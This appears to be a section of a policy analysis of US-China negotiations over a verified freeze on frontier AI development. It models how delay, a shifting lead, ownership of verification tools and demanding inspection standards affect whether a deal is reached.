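In Rubinstein's bargaining model, delay hurts both players and improves neither one's position. In an AI race, delay can improve one side's position, because the lead may change during the talks.

Suppose the leader in the frozen-lead example is now 6 months ahead, and the deal would freeze the lead at its size on the day both sides sign. The table shows what happens if the lead shrinks or grows by half a month each quarter while the reservation points stay at 4.2 and 6.2 months.

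| Wait before signing | Lead if it shrinks | Lead if it grows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months, both accept | 6 months, both accept |
| 3 months | 5.5 months, both accept | 6.5 months, follower refuses |
| 6 months | 5 months, both accept | 7 months, follower refuses |
| 12 months | 4 months, leader refuses | 8 months, follower refuses |

If the lead is shrinking, the leader gains from signing sooner. Signing today instead of in six months keeps it a month further ahead. The follower would rather wait, but no more than about 11 months, because after that the leader will no longer sign. If the lead is growing, the follower gains from signing sooner, and after about five weeks the gap is larger than the follower will accept. In both cases, if the two sides spend a full year building verification tools, they lose a deal that both would have accepted at the start.

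The two sides could still save the deal by adjusting the lead. If the lead has grown to 8 months, for example, the follower could keep training after the leader stops, until the lead is back to 6.2 months.

The reservation points would also move, unless both governments had foreseen the change. They are based on a forecast that a race would end with the leader 5 months ahead. If the lead fell by 2 months and both sides lowered that forecast to 3, the bargaining range would run from 2.2 to 4.2 months, and the leader would accept a freeze at 4 after all. If the lead grew by 2 months and both raised the forecast to 7, the range would run from 6.2 to 8.2, and the follower would accept 8. In both cases the delay would no longer prevent a deal, but it would shift 2 months of lead from one side to the other.

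Those 2 months equal the full width of the range. Doubling one side's loss from waiting moved the terms by only about a third of a month. With these numbers, the direction of the lead affects the terms far more than patience does.

A follower that expects to catch up may not need to stall. If the leader expects this too, the follower can demand better terms immediately. Stalling is more useful when the two disagree about the future and one thinks events will change the other's mind.

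### How far ahead the United States is

Estimates of the American lead differ partly because they measure different things.

| Who made the estimate | Size | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, in September 2026 (CBS News) | "At least a year, maybe a year and a half" | Not stated |
| IFP | About 8 months | What the two countries' models can do |
| Epoch AI | 7 months on average since 2023 | The same |
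| Supporters of an improvised crisis deal | About 6 months | How long ago American models were where Chinese ones are now |
| The same supporters | 8–10 months | How far China is from a model as capable as Mythos |
| The same supporters | 10–14 months | How long China would need to catch up if the United States stopped |

Trump's figure is well above the research estimates of the present gap, and he added that some people say two years. He gave no basis for his figure and had an obvious reason to boast. A longer figure might be defensible if it referred to computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that America has ten times as much computing power as China, worth a lead of one to two years. IFP also gives a tenfold advantage but connects it with a lead of only about 8 months, so the two sources disagree about how much time the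 extra computing power is worth.

The catch-up time is longer than the present gap because a halted leader gives the follower nothing new to copy. *America First*, an essay on American AI policy, similarly argues that coordinated pacing in the United States would probably slow open models elsewhere. If that is right, forced delay is less dangerous for the leader, which could stop for a few months while inspectors prepared and still be ahead. But the catch-up time of 10–14 months is a guess, and a leader that relied on all of it would have no margin for error.

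The US and China may not need to agree on the size of the American lead to reach a deal. Suppose the US thinks it is 12 months ahead and would stay 12 months ahead in a race, while China thinks the gap is 6 months and would stay at 6. Given the harms and cheating risks in the frozen-lead example, the US would demand a lead of at least 11.2 months and China would accept one of at most 7.2. No treaty that specifies the lead in months could satisfy both. But both would accept a simple freeze, because the US would expect it to preserve a 12-month lead and China would expect it to preserve a 6-month one.

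Optimism about how the lead will change is much more damaging. A leader that expects its 12-month lead to grow to 18 months won't accept a freeze at 12, and a follower that expects a 6-month gap to shrink to 2 months won't accept a freeze at 6.

Some evidence supports each expectation. IFP says that the United States and its allies can produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China. It thinks they have only a tenfold advantage in the computing power available for use, because China can still buy some American chips, smuggle others, have chips made through third countries and rent computing power abroad. Stricter controls could add several months to the lead, and stopping Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models (distillation) could add about seven more, according to an industry estimate that IFP cites. In the best case, the lead would exceed two years.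 The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports a similar scenario from Anthropic, with a lead of 12–24 months. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that these measures would restrain, and both forecasts depend on policies that Washington has only partly adopted.

Other evidence suggests the American lead could shrink. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, where local opposition has blocked or delayed dozens of data centre projects. IFP warns that American companies can't yet prevent a capable state from stealing a finished model, and such a theft could quickly erase the lead. China Books Review's *Before parity* argues that Washington should assume China will catch up, and use the short time before then to shape the rules.

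Both sides can cite American export controls as evidence that time favours them. Bessent said on 20 November that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it may buy because it was trying to build its own, and that it was "probably many years behind" (The Straits Times). In March 2025, an analyst in Global Times' *US 'China AI threat' narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* predicted that the restrictions would force Chinese companies to speed up their own research. If each government believes its own side's account, both will have a reason to wait.

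### What Washington and Beijing want

Trump has said he doesn't want to slow down while ahead. On the day Xi visited the White House in September, he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) describes the post as a sign of his continued opposition to guardrails. Two days later he said "we're leading China by a lot and we're going to keep it that way", according to CBS News.

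A verified freeze would also preserve the American lead. Trump's refusal therefore makes most sense if he expects the lead to grow, doubts that a freeze would hold, or imagines a slowdown that binds only American companies. The last explanation has some support. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports that earlier in September he had called efforts to slow AI development a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Ready-made verification could ease the fear of a one-sided slowdown, but it would not help if he plans to extend the lead.

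Beijing complains that American safety proposals would keep China behind. In his September essay, Amodei proposed a slowdown and also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chip-making equipment, and to act against smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. A Global Times editorial called the essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China". Chen Yixin, a senior Chinese security official, accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder other countries' innovation. An analysis from Fudan University describes the debate in Washington as being about how to preserve American dominance and stop China from catching up.

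These objections to being held back don't amount to a rejection of every limit. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, responded to Amodei's essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Poe Zhao points out in The Indian Express that Guo was responding to Amodei's framing, not taking a position on any particular way to pace development. Zhao expects Beijing to weigh the safety benefits and the competitive consequences of a proposal that also protects the American lead. At the White House, Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, which could fit either a cap or no cap.

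China's history makes the follower's position harder for it to accept. Tong Zhao, a nuclear arms control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, says in *MAD problem* that the "unequal treaties" of the 19th century left Chinese officials wary of deals that could lock the country into second place. The Council on Foreign Relations article *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* adds that Beijing would treat any limit on its AI capabilities as arms control, and that China is sceptical of arms control partly because it has never been through anything like the Cuban missile crisis.

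A freeze at today's gap may therefore look worse to Beijing than it does in the frozen-lead example, where the follower cares only about how many months behind it is. If the stigma of formal second place mattered as much to the follower as being one more month behind, the largest gap it would accept would fall from 6.2 months to 5.2. Beijing might then hold out for parity even if it expected the gap to grow somewhat in the meantime.

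IFP wants Washington to develop verification tools and extend its lead at the same time, partly because a longer lead would give it more leverage in negotiations. It would, but that leverage would shift the range of deals both sides would accept without widening it. If Washington spent five years developing tools while tightening chip controls, Beijing would find it hard to tell this from stalling. At half a month per quarter, the lead would grow by 10 months over those five years.

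### Who owns the tools

Whoever owns a verification tool can decide when it becomes available, as Washington did with the seismic station it offered Moscow in 1979. If the American government controlled the only working network taps, it could do the same, for instance by refusing an export licence.

The side that doesn't own the verification tool can stall by declining to trust it. Suppose American engineers finish a monitoring device in 12 months, and Chinese engineers then ask for another six to take it apart and look for hidden functions. The request is reasonable, but if the leader's advantage is shrinking by half a month each quarter, it will shrink by a month during the inspection. If the two teams had designed and inspected the device together, they could have done much of that checking during the first 12 months.

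IFP recommends that the two governments begin by discussing which technologies they would use, and whether they or a third party would carry out the checks, while each develops its own tools. These talks would reveal objections before either side had spent much money. However, separate development would still leave a long period of mutual inspection at the end, when a government could stall most easily. Published designs that factories in either country could build would help, since neither government could then withhold the tool.

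### Stalling by raising the standard

A government can also stall by asking for better verification than it needs. In Gan's main example, a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter a breakout, while a 90% chance takes six times as much monitoring. If a system that achieves 32% is ready and one that achieves 90% is two years away, a government can stall for two years by insisting on the higher figure. The Reagan administration did something like this when it rejected a method of measuring Soviet nuclear tests that earlier administrations had accepted.

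A follower is more likely to raise the standard for secrecy. It could say that it welcomes inspection but that inspectors must learn nothing about its models, which no existing tool can guarantee. It can also set conditions unrelated to tools, such as China Central Television's demand for audits of American companies. The Illinois law cited by the Center for American Progress won't require such audits until 2028.

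A government can set a demanding standard in good faith. A leader that would lose a great deal from a breakout has good reason to want more than a 32% chance of catching it, and laboratories have secrets to protect. How a government behaves as the tools improve is better evidence of whether it wants a deal than the standard alone. One that does should be willing to name its standard before the tests, keep to it when a tool passes and accept the same checks at home. It should also be more willing to sign a short interim deal with weaker checks. Even these signs can mislead, because a sincere government may raise its standard when someone finds a new way to cheat.

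Exposing a government that is stalling helps only if the exposure hurts it. Trump has told reporters that the United States won't slow down because it is ahead, so finished verification tools would reveal little about his position. But they would make it harder to defend Bessent's claim that a pause is impossible because China won't pause. Beijing might also come under pressure, since it presents itself as a supporter of AI governance and would have to explain why it had rejected a fair system that worked.

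The two powers could instead remove the reward for stalling by suspending their largest training runs while they talk. In Busch and Wen's model, this would change the game the two sides play while they disagree. If the lead stayed the same, neither side could improve its terms by delaying. Inspectors could check the suspension with simple methods at known data centres. The suspension should have an end date, because the follower could otherwise prolong the talks and add chips while the leader's largest runs were suspended.

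### When the leader should wait

A leader whose lead is growing may have a good reason not to sign yet. Waiting another month is worthwhile if

*g* > *h* + *ps*

Here *g* is how much the terms improve in a month, *h* is the harm from another month of racing, *p* is the chance that the opportunity for a deal disappears during that month, and *s* is how much better the deal is for the leader than racing. All but *p* are measured in months of lead.

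If the lead grows by half a month each quarter and the terms improve with it, *g* is about 0.17. Suppose *h* is 0.05. The midpoint of the bargaining range, 5.2 months, is 1 month above the leader's reservation point, so *s* is 1. If the chance of losing the opportunity is 2% a month, as in ordinary times, the expected monthly loss from waiting is 0.07. This is less than *g*, so the leader should wait. In a political window that lasts six months on average, the monthly chance is about 15% and the expected loss rises to 0.20. This is more than *g*, so the leader should sign.

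The case for waiting is also weaker if the race is more dangerous than assumed here. If *h* were 0.2, the leader should sign even in ordinary times. Both powers would install more chips during the wait, which in Gan's model shortens the response window and makes a later deal more expensive to verify.

The formula depends on the follower conceding more as the gap widens. A follower that thinks the widening is temporary may concede nothing, in which case the leader gains nothing by waiting. If the follower already expects the gap to widen, the leader can get the better terms now. Waiting therefore helps the leader mainly when it would persuade a doubtful follower that the trend is real.

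A follower that is catching up faces the same calculation, but it has another reason not to wait too long. In Gan's model, cooperation between nearly equal rivals may never start. If China waited until it could negotiate as an equal, it might get the status it wants after inspectors could no longer protect either side.

A growing lead also lets the leader slow down alone. IFP suggests that a longer lead would let American companies move computing power from automated AI research to safety, security and commercial products. A country eight months ahead could stop for three months and probably still be ahead, without needing to inspect anyone. The leader would then have less need of a deal, and any reluctance to sign one would be sincere. But if safety work required a pause much longer than the time China needed to catch up, the leader would have to return to the talks after losing part of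 its lead.
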